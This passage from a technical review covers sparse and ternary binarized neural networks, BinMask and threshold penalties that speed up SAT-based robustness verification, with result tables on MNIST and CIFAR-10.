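### Repairing the output layer

Zeros cause a problem in the last block, where the formula compares the scores of the classes. If cᵢₜ is the weight from activation t to class i, and qᵢ is that class's constant, then class i scores at least as high as class j when

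(cᵢ₁ − cⱼ₁)s₁ + … + (cᵢₙ − cⱼₙ)sₙ ≥ qⱼ − qᵢ.

When all the weights are +1 or −1, each difference in brackets is −2, 0 or 2. Dividing the comparison by two leaves coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, which makes it an ordinary cardinality constraint. With ternary weights, a difference can also be −1 or 1. Some activations then count twice as much as others, which a cardinality constraint can't express because it counts every literal once.

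Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two activations and two classes. The weights are 1 and 0 for class 0, and −1 and −1 for class 1, with constants 0.5 and −0.1. Class 0 scores at least as high as class 1 when

s₀ + 0.5 ≥ −s₀ − s₁ − 0.1, or 2s₀ + s₁ ≥ −0.6.

Replacing each s with 2x − 1 and dividing by two gives

2x₀ + x₁ ≥ 1.2.

The left side is a whole number, so it must be at least 2. To remove the coefficient 2, the encoding program adds a new variable x₀′, requires it to equal x₀, and writes

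x₀ + x₀′ + x₁ ≥ 2.

This is an ordinary cardinality constraint again. Jia and Rinard solve the problem the same way, by listing a literal twice. The repair adds little overhead because it affects only the comparisons between classes. In a network with 100 activations before the output, each comparison has at most 200 literals.

### Results on three datasets

Narodytska and colleagues tested the method on the fully connected architecture described earlier, with four hidden layers of 500 to 100 neurons. They took the starting weights from a trained full-precision network. The datasets were MNIST, the MNIST variant with photographs behind the digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

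| Dataset | Nonzero weights, dense | Nonzero weights, ternary | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 623,000 | 32,000 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 623,000 | 37,000 | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| MNIST with backgrounds | 623,000 | 41,000 | 74.3% | 78.2% |

The ternary networks kept only 5% to 7% of the weights, whereas applying the quantile cut-off once to the finished dense network would have kept 20% to 40%. On MNIST, the average number of inputs in use per neuron, including output neurons, fell from about 560 to about 29.

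The verification tests used robustness queries on 100 images from each dataset, at six values of ε from 1 to 20 grey levels. On the digits with backgrounds, altered images looked identical to the originals at ε = 3 but visibly different at ε = 20. The PySAT toolkit turned the constraints into clauses, and the CDCL solver Glucose had 100 seconds for each query.

For the sparse networks, including those trained with the extra terms described below and in a later section, Glucose finished at least 95% of the queries in every case but one. An exact speedup cannot be calculated because there are no solving times for the dense networks.

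The formulas for the ternary networks at ε = 5 averaged 63,000 variables and 224,000 clauses on MNIST. The dense MNIST network from 2018 was smaller but needed roughly 22 times as many of each. Part of this difference may arise because the 2020 networks reduce each pixel to one bit before the first layer, which turns many inputs into constants.

Sparsity also helped CPLEX, so its benefit is not limited to formulas made of clauses. CPLEX still solved fewer queries than Glucose. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, medium values of ε were harder for CPLEX than small or large ones, a pattern that did not appear with the SAT solver.

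### Why accuracy did not fall

Two of the three networks became more accurate after losing about 95% of their weights, improving by 2.0 and 3.9 percentage points. The MNIST network's accuracy fell by 0.1 points, or about ten of the 10,000 test images. One likely reason for the improvements is that a binary weight must add or subtract its input, even an irrelevant one, while a ternary weight can be zero and leave it out.

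Adding zeros also reduced error in earlier experiments. When Faraone and colleagues raised the cut-off from zero in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the error fell by up to 1.4 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found that a 20-layer convolutional network had the lowest error when 30% to 50% of its weights were zero, and that the error rose when more were zero. They conjecture that ternary weights reduce overfitting in deeper networks, but that too many zeros leave a network with too little capacity.

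The share of weights that can be set to zero varies widely between networks. Faraone and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network with 36.4 million weights, of which 97.6% were zero. Its error was 0.93%, compared with 0.96% for the binary version. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 92.3% zeros had an error of 10.8%, compared with 11.4% for its binary version. In *Pruning Binarized Neural Networks*, Rubiales and David (2026) used a different method to prune 70% of VGG11, a convolutional network, without losing accuracy. They put the previous best result for binarized networks at 41%. The savings on small images of digits and clothing are therefore a poor guide to the savings possible in other networks.

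On the digits with backgrounds, training a large network and making it sparse worked better than training a small dense one. Narodytska also reports a smaller network with about 200,000 weights. Its ternary version kept 26,000 of them, and accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.2%. The larger ternary network had a fifth as many nonzero weights as the small dense one and was about five points more accurate.

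### Adding an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error that training minimizes. Its gradient has the same size for every nonzero weight, so it pulls small and large copies toward zero at the same rate. A copy stays above the cut-off only if the training data keeps pushing it away from zero.

Narodytska and colleagues trained each ternary network again with such a penalty. The formula sizes below are averages at ε = 5.

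| Dataset | L1 penalty | Nonzero weights | Accuracy | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 32,000 | 96.4% | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| MNIST | yes | 20,000 | 96.0% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 37,000 | 84.1% | 34,000 | 116,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 35,000 | 83.7% | 34,000 | 115,000 |
| MNIST with backgrounds | no | 41,000 | 78.2% | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| MNIST with backgrounds | yes | 36,000 | 78.4% | 17,000 | 53,000 |

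The penalty shortened solving times greatly on MNIST and slightly on the other two datasets. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and did not reduce it on the digits with backgrounds.

On MNIST, the number of weights fell by 38% but the number of clauses by 91%. If every neuron had lost the same share of its inputs, n·b would have fallen by only about 61%. The penalty must have changed something else, such as which neurons lost their inputs or how high their thresholds were. Narodytska and colleagues do not break the weights down by layer, so we cannot tell what else changed. On Fashion-MNIST, the number of weights and the size of the formula barely changed.

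The penalty also made the MNIST network harder to attack. At ε = 5, the solver found a harmful change for only 13 of the 100 images. The penalty made little difference to robustness on the other two datasets.

A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy much more. Jia and Rinard used adversarial examples to train two ternary conv-small networks on MNIST, each with a different penalty strength. The weaker penalty gave 80% sparsity and 94.72% natural accuracy, but the solver reached its one-hour limit on two of 40 images. The stronger penalty gave 93% sparsity and no timeouts, and it cut the median solving time from 0.105 to 0.002 seconds, but natural accuracy fell to 89.53%.

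### Tuning and uneven sparsity

According to Jia and Rinard, one weakness of ternary quantization is that T and the L1 penalty have to be tuned together. The penalty determines how close the copies come to zero, and T determines how close they must be to be set to zero. With T = 0.005, Jia and Rinard needed a penalty five times as strong on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST to reach about the same overall sparsity as their own method. Trying each new combination means training another network.

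Faraone and colleagues had noticed a related problem with L1 penalties, which shrink all the real-valued copies but do not necessarily turn more of the ternary weights into zeros. A higher cut-off does so directly, so they used a high cut-off and applied an L2 (squared) penalty to the ternary weights instead of the copies. This penalty pulls the copies of nonzero weights toward the cut-off. Once a copy falls below the cut-off, its ternary weight is zero and so is the penalty's gradient, which makes it easier for the weight to become nonzero again if needed. The cut-off and the strength of the penalty still have to be chosen.

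The other weakness is that the zeros are spread unevenly across the layers. In convolutional networks, a single cut-off usually leaves the convolutional layers much denser than the fully connected ones, and the convolutional layers account for most of the solver's work. Faraone and colleagues found that the first two convolutional layers of their CIFAR-10 network kept around 80% of their weights for most values of the cut-off.

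This unevenness can improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues got better results from applying the same cut-off rule to every layer than from fixing the share of zeros in each, because the rule let sparsity vary between layers. Faraone and colleagues also saw it as a benefit that training determined how many zeros each layer could tolerate. Both groups wanted small, accurate networks and did not consider solvers.

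## Sparsity spread evenly over the layers

In a fully connected network, each weight belongs to one neuron and adds at most one literal to one constraint, so the share of zero weights equals the share of literals removed from the formula. In a convolutional network, the formula needs a separate constraint for every position of a filter, so a single nonzero filter weight can appear dozens or hundreds of times. Most of the network's weights, however, are usually in one fully connected layer, where each appears only once. Two networks with the same total sparsity can therefore have formulas of very different sizes.

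### Counting the literals of one filter

The conv-small network of Jia and Rinard has 16 filters in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and an output layer of 10. Its filters cover 4 × 4 patches and move two pixels at a time. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image, they are applied at 14 × 14 positions in the first layer and 7 × 7 in the second.

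A filter in the second layer reads a 4 × 4 patch from all 16 channels of the first, so it has 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 weights. It produces one constraint of 256 literals at each of 49 positions, or 12,544 literals in all. A neuron in the fully connected layer has 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 weights and produces one constraint with 1,568 literals. The filter has about a sixth as many weights as the neuron but adds eight times as many literals to the formula. Setting a weight to zero removes 49 literals if it belongs to the filter and one if it belongs to the neuron.

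The table extends this count to the whole network, with every weight nonzero. It does not adjust for the edges of the image, where filters have fewer real inputs.

| Layer | Weights | Uses of each weight | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 256 | 196 | 50,176 |
| Second convolutional | 8,192 | 49 | 401,408 |
| Fully connected | 156,800 | 1 | 156,800 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

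The fully connected layer has 94% of the weights but only 26% of the literals. The second convolutional layer has 5% of the weights and 66% of the literals. (The count for the first layer is an upper limit, since pixels that cannot change their quantized value within ε become constants.)

Total sparsity therefore mostly reflects the sparsity of the fully connected layer. Ternary quantization puts most of its zeros there, where each zero removes only one literal.

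### How BinMask works

The ternary rule uses one real-valued copy to decide both the sign of a weight and whether to keep it. BinMask uses two numbers. Each weight has its usual copy W and a separate mask value M, and the forward pass uses

effective weight = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2.

The second factor is 1 if M is positive and 0 if M is negative. With W = −0.008 and M = 0.004, the effective weight is −1. If M falls to −0.001, the effective weight becomes 0, whatever the value of W.

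Training updates both numbers, using the straight-through estimator for both signs. While a weight is masked out, W receives no gradient from the error because the second factor is zero. M still receives a gradient, and M rises if restoring the weight with its old sign would lower the error. In the example, a weight that returns is −1 again. Under the ternary rule, by contrast, a weight can change from −1 to +1 only if its copy crosses the whole band of values that count as zero.

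Jia and Rinard draw the starting values of M from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 and take their absolute values, so every mask starts positive and training begins with a dense network. Weight decay, a pull toward zero, acts only on the positive masks. *Effective Neural Network L_0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023) describes such a penalty in detail. The algorithm adds the same constant to the gradient of every mask that is on and nothing to those that are off. The penalty therefore depends on how many weights remain, not on the size of their copies.

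BinMask needs no weight cut-off T, because the threshold for M is always zero, but the decay still needs some tuning. Jia and Rinard set it to 10⁻⁷ for most convolutional networks and to 10⁻⁵ for the fully connected MNIST network. They used 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the undefended conv-large networks on CIFAR-10, which were not sparse enough at 10⁻⁷.

Why BinMask makes the layers more evenly sparse is less obvious, and one reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper asked for an explanation. A likely explanation is that the ternary rule removes a weight only while its copy lies in a narrow band around zero, and strong gradients in either direction push the copy out of this band. In a convolutional layer, each weight's gradient sums contributions from every position, which may be why so few of these weights stay at zero. With BinMask, a strong gradient can also push M below zero and remove the weight. The formula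 doesn't force the layers to be equally sparse, though. A fixed pruning rate for each layer would do that, but it would require repeated retraining.

### Ternary weights against BinMask on conv-small

Jia and Rinard trained undefended conv-small networks with both methods and adjusted the ternary penalty until total sparsity was similar. MiniSatCS then searched for adversarial examples on 40 random test images, at ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, with a limit of one hour per image. Solving times are in seconds.

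| | MNIST, ternary | MNIST, BinMask | CIFAR-10, ternary | CIFAR-10, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, first convolutional layer | 16% | 91% | 16% | 84% |
| Zeros, second convolutional layer | 40% | 90% | 48% | 85% |
| Zeros, fully connected layer | 84% | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Zeros, output layer | 36% | 92% | 23% | 87% |
| Zeros, whole network | 81% | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| Mean solving time | 756.288 | 0.002 | 0.267 | 0.003 |
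| Median solving time | 4.281 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Longest solving time | 3,600 (limit) | 0.007 | 5.707 | 0.005 |
| Natural accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% | 54.78% | 55.22% |

On MNIST, BinMask lowered the mean time by a factor of more than 300,000 and accuracy by 0.24 percentage points. Six ternary queries reached the time limit and account for 540 of the 756 seconds. The ratio of the medians, about 2,000, better describes the speedup on a typical image.

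The speedup on CIFAR-10 is more modest. The median solve time only halved, and the mean fell about 90-fold largely because the ternary network had one very slow image. The solver didn't prove either network robust on any of the 40 images, so we can't tell from this comparison how long such proofs would take.

Literal counts fit these results better than weight counts do. On MNIST, the BinMask network has about 11% fewer nonzero weights than the ternary one, but by the count used above it has about 71,000 literals instead of 309,000. Its neurons in the second convolutional layer have 26 inputs on average, compared with 154 in the ternary network. On CIFAR-10, the BinMask network has more nonzero weights, about 44,000 compared with 38,000, but a third as many literals.

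Because Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, chance could explain some of the difference. An earlier version of their paper gives a partial check by comparing other conv-small networks that read pixels at 256 levels, at ε = 0.01. The layer sparsities were similar, and BinMask was again much faster, with mean times of 0.0004 against 965 seconds on MNIST and 0.31 against 381 seconds on CIFAR-10. But this time its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.7 points lower than the ternary network's.

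BinMask also sped up solvers other than MiniSatCS. On the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, it reduced the mean time about 80-fold for MiniSat, about 700-fold for Z3 and more than fourfold for RoundingSat.

### Matching accuracy, then sparsity

The two adversarially trained ternary networks described under the L1 penalty allow a fairer comparison. Jia and Rinard chose the weaker penalty to match BinMask's accuracy and the stronger one to match its sparsity. The table compares both networks with a BinMask network that has the same conv-small architecture and the same training bound, ε = 0.3 on MNIST. Verifiable accuracy and solving times were measured on the same 40 images.

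| Network | Natural accuracy | Total sparsity | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) | Timeouts | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary, weak penalty | 94.72% | 80% | 186.935 | 0.105 | 5% | 30% |
| Ternary, strong penalty | 89.53% | 93% | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 | 35% |
| BinMask | 94.31% | 94% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 52% |

The typical query took roughly 100 times as long on the ternary network as on a BinMask network of about the same accuracy. When the two networks were about equally sparse, their speeds were nearly the same, but the ternary network was 4.8 points less accurate. In this setting, BinMask's advantage is that it can make a network sparse enough for the solver to verify quickly while still classifying well.

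BinMask also had the highest verifiable accuracy, and Jia and Rinard suggest that it makes the network more robust by limiting its capacity. With 40 images, the gap between 35% and 52% is seven images.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained conv-small networks had 95% zeros with ternary weights and 96% with BinMask. Both took about one or two milliseconds per image to verify, and the BinMask network was 5.2 percentage points more accurate.

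### Where sparsity is not enough

The speed advantage largely disappears on conv-large, which has four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Jia and Rinard (2020) give the full comparison in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, again with 40 images per network and a one-hour limit.

| Dataset and training | Method | Total sparsity | Natural accuracy | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) | Timeouts |
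|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | ternary | 86% | 99.07% | 2,522 | 3,600 | 68% |
| MNIST, undefended | BinMask | 86% | 98.94% | 2,595 | 3,600 | 70% |
| MNIST, adversarial | ternary | 91% | 96.89% | 2,828 | 3,600 | 78% |
| MNIST, adversarial | BinMask | 82% | 98.88% | 2,443 | 3,600 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | ternary | 89% | 69.25% | 823 | 1.860 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | BinMask | 94% | 67.46% | 300 | 3.201 | 5% |
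| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ternary | 94% | 34.60% | 242 | 0.047 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | BinMask | 88% | 53.91% | 206 | 0.052 | 5% |

Neither method is consistently faster. On the undefended CIFAR-10 networks, BinMask had fewer timeouts but a longer median time. Other solvers did worse. On the easiest of the four BinMask networks, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 exceeded the limit on every image.

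BinMask did spread the zeros more evenly. From the first layer to the last, the undefended MNIST networks had these sparsities:

- ternary: 9%, 21%, 21%, 28%, 90%, 87% and 41%;
- BinMask: 84%, 61%, 65%, 61%, 87%, 86% and 70%.

By the same counting method as before, this halves the number of literals, from about 8.1 million to 4.1 million. That is still more than 50 times as many as in the BinMask version of conv-small.

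Jia and Rinard attribute the long times to high neuron thresholds, which averaged 115.3 in the ternary network and 119.4 in the BinMask one. The averages are probably close because they count each filter once, regardless of how many positions it covers. The two hidden fully connected layers, with 512 neurons each, therefore dominate the average, and both methods left them about equally sparse. Thresholds in the middle convolutional layers probably fell, but not far enough.

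With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, BinMask's natural accuracy was 19 points higher than the ternary network's, but the solver verified none of its 40 images as robust, compared with 10% for the ternary network. This result is an exception to the general claim in the supplement that BinMask gives higher natural and verifiable accuracy under adversarial training.

### Even layers or sparse early layers?

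Jia and Rinard say the benefit of BinMask is that it balances sparsity across the layers, but they explain this benefit by noting that convolutional layers reuse their weights. Weight reuse is a reason to make the convolutional layers sparse, whether or not the other layers are equally sparse. One reviewer called the link between imbalance and slow solving a hypothesis with some empirical evidence.

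The conv-small experiments cannot separate the two explanations. On MNIST, the fully connected layer was 84% zeros in one network and 83% in the other, so its sparsity can hardly explain the difference. But the convolutional layers became sparser as sparsity became more even across the network. The output layer also became much sparser, although it has few literals. The networks also differed in robustness, with the solver verifying 52% of the images for the BinMask network and none for the ternary one. Jia and Rinard found elsewhere that networks trained to be more robust are usually faster to verify.

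At the same total sparsity, making the early layers sparser than the rest gives a smaller formula than spreading the zeros evenly. If every layer of conv-small on MNIST had 84% zeros, the formula would have about 98,000 literals. With 95% zeros in the convolutional layers and 83.4% in the large fully connected layer, total sparsity would be the same, but the formula would have only about 49,000 literals. The less even network might be less accurate, however.

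A direct test would compare networks with equally sparse convolutional layers but different sparsity in the fully connected layer. Another useful test would use ternary quantization with a separate cut-off for each layer, to check whether BinMask is needed to make the convolutional layers sparse. The published experiments include neither test. Jia and Rinard have released their code, trained networks and list of training tasks, so other researchers could run both.

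### BinMask beyond verification

In their 2023 paper, Jia and Rinard credit a 2019 method for training binary masks with a formula similar to BinMask's. That method updated weights and masks in separate steps, which required more computation. The 2023 paper treats BinMask as a general form of L0 regularization, which penalizes the number of nonzero weights instead of their size. Finding the best mask exactly is NP-hard, so training by gradient descent only approximates it. The 2023 version starts every mask at 0.3 and leaves the masks fixed for the first tenth of training, when the weights change most erratically.

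Jia and Rinard applied BinMask to ResNet32 and VGG19, two real-valued image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With little or no penalty, some networks reached up to 97% sparsity without a statistically significant change in accuracy. Training took 3% longer than for a dense ResNet32 and 11% longer than for a dense VGG19. BinMask was more accurate than ProbMask, a leading method that samples masks at random, at all the highest sparsities, but less accurate in a few other cases on CIFAR-100.

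They also trained networks to predict pancreatic cancer from health records. BinMask and an L1 penalty gave almost the same AUC (0.834 and 0.836), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the disease above one who does not. BinMask used 1.8% of the weights, compared with 7.1% for L1.

Jia and Rinard conclude that learning masks separately from weights is a key to good results. But ProbMask also separates them, so comparing it with BinMask does not test that idea. None of these experiments involved a solver.

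Later work on BNN solvers has not always used sparse networks. Yang and colleagues mention sparsity as a way to speed up verification but tested their solver only on dense networks. Its input format could represent sparse networks without change.

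## Lower neuron thresholds and the balance of activations

Neurons in conv-large kept high thresholds even with BinMask, so Jia and Rinard added a training penalty on high thresholds. With it, MiniSatCS solved queries on adversarially trained conv-large networks in under a hundredth of a second on average, but natural accuracy fell by 1.5 to 19 percentage points. The penalty also works against a common aim in training accurate binarized networks, that each neuron output its two values about equally often.

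### Why a low threshold helps the solver

Jia and Rinard give three reasons for lowering the threshold b, using the "at most" form of the constraint, in which a neuron is true when at most b of its n literals are true. The first is that the sequential counter needs about n·b extra variables, so its size shrinks in proportion to b.

The second reason is that the solver may be able to infer the output earlier, from fewer literals. With 20 inputs, "at most 2 true" becomes false once three literals are true, whereas "at most 10 true" can be decided only once 11 literals are true or 10 are false.

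However, the solver can infer that "at most 2 true" holds only once 18 literals are false. The number of literals needed to infer that a constraint holds and the number needed to infer that it fails always add up to n + 1, so a lower threshold reduces one and increases the other. A lower threshold helps most when the result that needs fewer literals is also the more common one.

Learned clauses show the same trade-off. In Yang and colleagues' solver, lowering the threshold b shortens the reason for inferring that at least b literals are true but lengthens the reason for inferring that fewer than b are true.

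### The entropy argument

Jia and Rinard's third reason is that a low threshold makes the output more predictable. They measure this with entropy. If the output is true with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

The measure of balance is 1 when a neuron's two outputs are equally likely and 0 when its output is certain. Jia and Rinard assume that the literals are independent and that each is true half the time. With 20 literals, all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations are then equally likely. At most two literals are true in 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 of them, and at most ten are true in 616,666.

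| Constraint on 20 literals | Probability that it holds | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| at most 2 true | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| at most 5 true | 0.021 | 0.145 |
| at most 7 true | 0.132 | 0.562 |
| at most 10 true | 0.588 | 0.977 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 2 removes more than 99% of the entropy. A solver that assumed "at most 2 true" was false would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases. (Jia and Rinard call the entropy a concave function of b. It is in fact bell-shaped, but the argument needs only a peak near the middle.)

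Both parts of the assumption matter. If the literals are independent but each is true only 10% of the time, "at most 2 true" holds with probability 0.677 and has an entropy of 0.91 bits, almost the maximum of 1 bit. If each literal is true half the time but all 20 always agree, the constraint holds exactly half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit. A threshold of 2 makes the output predictable only if the number of true literals is usually well above 2.

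In a real network, a hidden neuron's inputs are outputs of earlier neurons that all respond to the same image, so they are not independent and may not be equally likely to take either value. Coin flips describe the solver's guesses better than they describe these inputs, because MiniSatCS chooses the values of its branching variables at random. But propagation sets many of the other variables, and their values depend on the guesses.

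### The penalty

Cardinality bound decay (CBD) adds the following term to the training error for each neuron:

η·max(b − τ, 0).

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is the value of b below which the penalty is zero. With τ = 5, a neuron with b = 12 adds 7η and a neuron with b = 4 adds nothing. Above τ the slope is always η, so the penalty pushes equally hard on thresholds of 6 and 150.

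One reviewer asked Jia and Rinard whether they had tried other values of τ. The published paper describes τ = 5 as a good choice among a few values but gives no results for the others.

The effect of the penalty on a neuron is easier to see if we write the threshold in terms of batch normalization. Let m be the average number of true literals over the training data and d the standard deviation of that number. If α is positive, the neuron is true when the count is at least

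b = m − (γ/α)·d,

rounded up. Training can lower b by raising the shift γ, which moves the threshold away from the average count. It can also lower the average itself, either by removing inputs or by changing the signs of weights so that the literals are true less often.

### Is it enough to push thresholds down?

The entropy argument implies that a threshold far above n/2 is as good as one far below it. Jia and Rinard nevertheless penalize only high thresholds. They point out that "at most b of the literals are true" is equivalent to "at least n − b of their negations are true", and conclude that training need only minimize b.

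Reversing the signs of α and all of a neuron's weights leaves the neuron's function unchanged and replaces the threshold b with n − b. Every neuron with a high threshold therefore has an equivalent with a low one, so the penalty does not limit what a neuron can compute.

CBD's penalty doesn't always match how hard a neuron is for a solver. "At least 18 of 20 true" is easy, because the solver can infer that it is false from three false literals, but its penalty is 13η. The penalty for "at least 10 of 20 true", which is much harder, is only 5η. Gradient descent is also unlikely to reverse all the signs at once, so the penalty would tend to push the first neuron's threshold down through the difficult middle range. Penalizing the smaller of b and n − b, where b is the threshold and n is the number of inputs, would avoid this.

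The flaw may matter little in practice. Thresholds in an ordinary network lie near n/2, no farther from the bottom of their range than from the top, and the measured speedups show that lowering them works.

### Results on conv-large

Jia and Rinard trained conv-large networks with BinMask, adversarial examples and four values of η. The solving times below are for 40 test images with a limit of one hour each.

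| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | η = 0 | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 10⁻⁴ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean threshold | 148.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest threshold | 364.0 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Mean solving time (s) | 2,443 | 32.8 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Longest solving time (s) | 3,600 (limit) | 1,288 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Natural accuracy | 98.88% | 97.37% | 96.97% | 96.26% |
| PGD accuracy | 89.23% | 87.60% | 87.82% | 87.82% |
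| Total sparsity | 82% | 89% | 89% | 87% |

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | η = 0 | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 10⁻⁴ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean threshold | 123.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Highest threshold | 312.0 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Mean solving time (s) | 206 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Longest solving time (s) | 3,600 (limit) | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Natural accuracy | 53.91% | 40.80% | 38.75% | 35.17% |
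| PGD accuracy | 15.32% | 27.06% | 26.22% | 24.69% |
| Total sparsity | 88% | 94% | 87% | 90% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty reduced the mean solving time by a factor of almost 500,000. The true factor is higher, since 65% of the queries without the penalty hit the time limit. The penalty also lowered natural accuracy by 2.6 points.

Even the weakest penalty lowered the mean MNIST threshold to 4.3. One image still took 1,288 seconds to verify, which accounts for nearly all of the 32.8-second mean. Making the penalty ten times stronger removed this outlier but lowered accuracy by another 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty was already enough. Stronger ones saved about a millisecond per image and lowered accuracy by up to 5.6 more points.

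With the penalty, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.91% to 40.80%, while PGD accuracy rose from 15.32% to 27.06%. Jia and Rinard suggest that the penalty favors robustness over natural accuracy. They quote 42.81% natural and 28.69% PGD accuracy for a real-valued network with the same architecture, trained for the same ε. The network with the weakest penalty comes close to both figures, so much of the drop in natural accuracy may be the loss that usually accompanies robustness. Stronger penalties lowered both accuracies.

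MNIST shows no such gain. PGD accuracy fell slightly with the first penalty and then stayed almost flat, and one reviewer remarked that it followed no noticeable pattern as η changed. Verifiable accuracy is hard to compare because, without CBD, the solver timed out on 65% of the 40 MNIST images, which may or may not be robust. It proved 5% robust without CBD and 52% with the strongest penalty. The comparison is clearer on CIFAR-10. Without CBD, the solver proved none of the images robust and timed out on 5%, so verifiable accuracy was at most 5%. With η = 10⁻⁴, it was 20%.

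The penalty lowered natural accuracy from 67.46% to 63.18% on undefended CIFAR-10 networks and from 98.94% to 96.88% on undefended MNIST networks.

### Thresholds and sparsity

The undefended CIFAR-10 networks also show that low thresholds help even when a network is less sparse. With CBD, 88% of the weights were zero, compared with 94% without it, so the penalty roughly doubled the number of nonzero weights. The mean solving time still fell from 300 to 1.4 seconds, and the median from 3.2 to 0.05 seconds.

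In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, total sparsity was almost the same at η = 0 and η = 10⁻⁴ (88% and 87%), as was first-layer sparsity (95% and 94%), but solving was more than 20,000 times faster with the penalty. Jia and Rinard conclude that thresholds and sparsity are different measures of difficulty. They don't report the sparsity of the middle convolutional layers in these networks, so a shift of zeros toward those layers could explain part of the speedup.

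The smaller encoding cannot be the only reason for the speedup. RoundingSat needs no counter variables, yet its mean time on the same pair of CIFAR-10 networks fell from 301 seconds without CBD to 0.22 seconds with it. MiniSat, which uses counters, ran out of memory on the network without CBD and took 0.22 seconds on the one with it.

### When a few neurons keep high thresholds

CBD works less well with ternary weights. Jia and Rinard tested the two together on undefended conv-large networks for MNIST. CBD made the ternary networks denser, so Jia and Rinard increased the weight decay fivefold to keep sparsity comparable.

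| Training | Mean threshold | Highest threshold | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) | Timeouts | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 115.3 | not reported | 2,522 | 3,600 | 68% | 99.07% |
| Ternary + CBD | 4.3 | 146.3 | 886 | 21.7 | 20% | 95.58% |
| Ternary + CBD, 10 times stronger | 3.2 | 157.7 | 342 | 4.7 | 5% | 92.91% |
| BinMask + CBD | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.664 | 0.028 | 0 | 96.88% |

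The second and fourth networks have similar mean thresholds, but the ternary one took over 1,000 times as long to verify on average. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the few neurons whose thresholds stayed near 150. A tenfold stronger penalty did not lower these thresholds and lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points. This fits the penalty's linear form, which pushes equally hard on all thresholds above 5. If the training data strongly favors high thresholds in a few neurons, the penalty mostly lowers the thresholds of the others. A squared penalty would push hardest on the highest thresholds, but Jia and Rinard report results only for the linear one.

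High thresholds are only part of the explanation. The stronger penalty cut the mean time by more than half even though the highest threshold rose slightly. The convolutional layers of the ternary and BinMask networks may also differ in density, as they did without CBD.

With adversarial training, the highest threshold in the ternary network was 73.1, and the mean solving time was 0.034 seconds. But CBD reduced this network's natural accuracy from 96.89% to 81.33%, while the BinMask network with CBD had an accuracy of 96.26%.

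### Why designers of accurate networks want balance

Researchers who train binarized networks for accuracy usually try to keep neurons away from constant outputs. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Activation Distribution for Training Binarized Deep Networks*, call the problem degeneration: nearly all the values entering a neuron's sign function have the same sign, so its output hardly ever changes. They penalize it with

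(max(|M| − k·D, 0))²,

where M and D are the mean and standard deviation of those values over a batch of images. With k = 1, the penalty starts when the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. For normally distributed values, this allows a neuron to output +1 between 16% and 84% of the time. The penalty therefore rules out strong imbalance without requiring an even split.

Adding this penalty and two related ones raised the accuracy of a binarized AlexNet, an image classifier, from 36.1% to 41.3% on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. The accuracy of a wider version rose from 48.3% to 53.8%. The other two penalties address problems with the substitute gradient of the sign function, so balance may not account for the whole gain. Ding and colleagues also note that some earlier designs used more neurons so that enough would still work after others became constant.

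In *Forward and Backward Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Networks* (2019), Qin, Gong and colleagues use the same entropy formula as Jia and Rinard but try to maximize it. They subtract the average weight from each weight before taking the signs, so that about half the signs are positive and half negative. If all inputs have the same average, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the weighted sum averages zero and the neuron's output is close to balanced.

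Balanced weights also keep the threshold near n/2, which is the hardest value for a solver according to the entropy argument. Qin and colleagues' method outperformed earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it also includes a new gradient estimator, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from balance.

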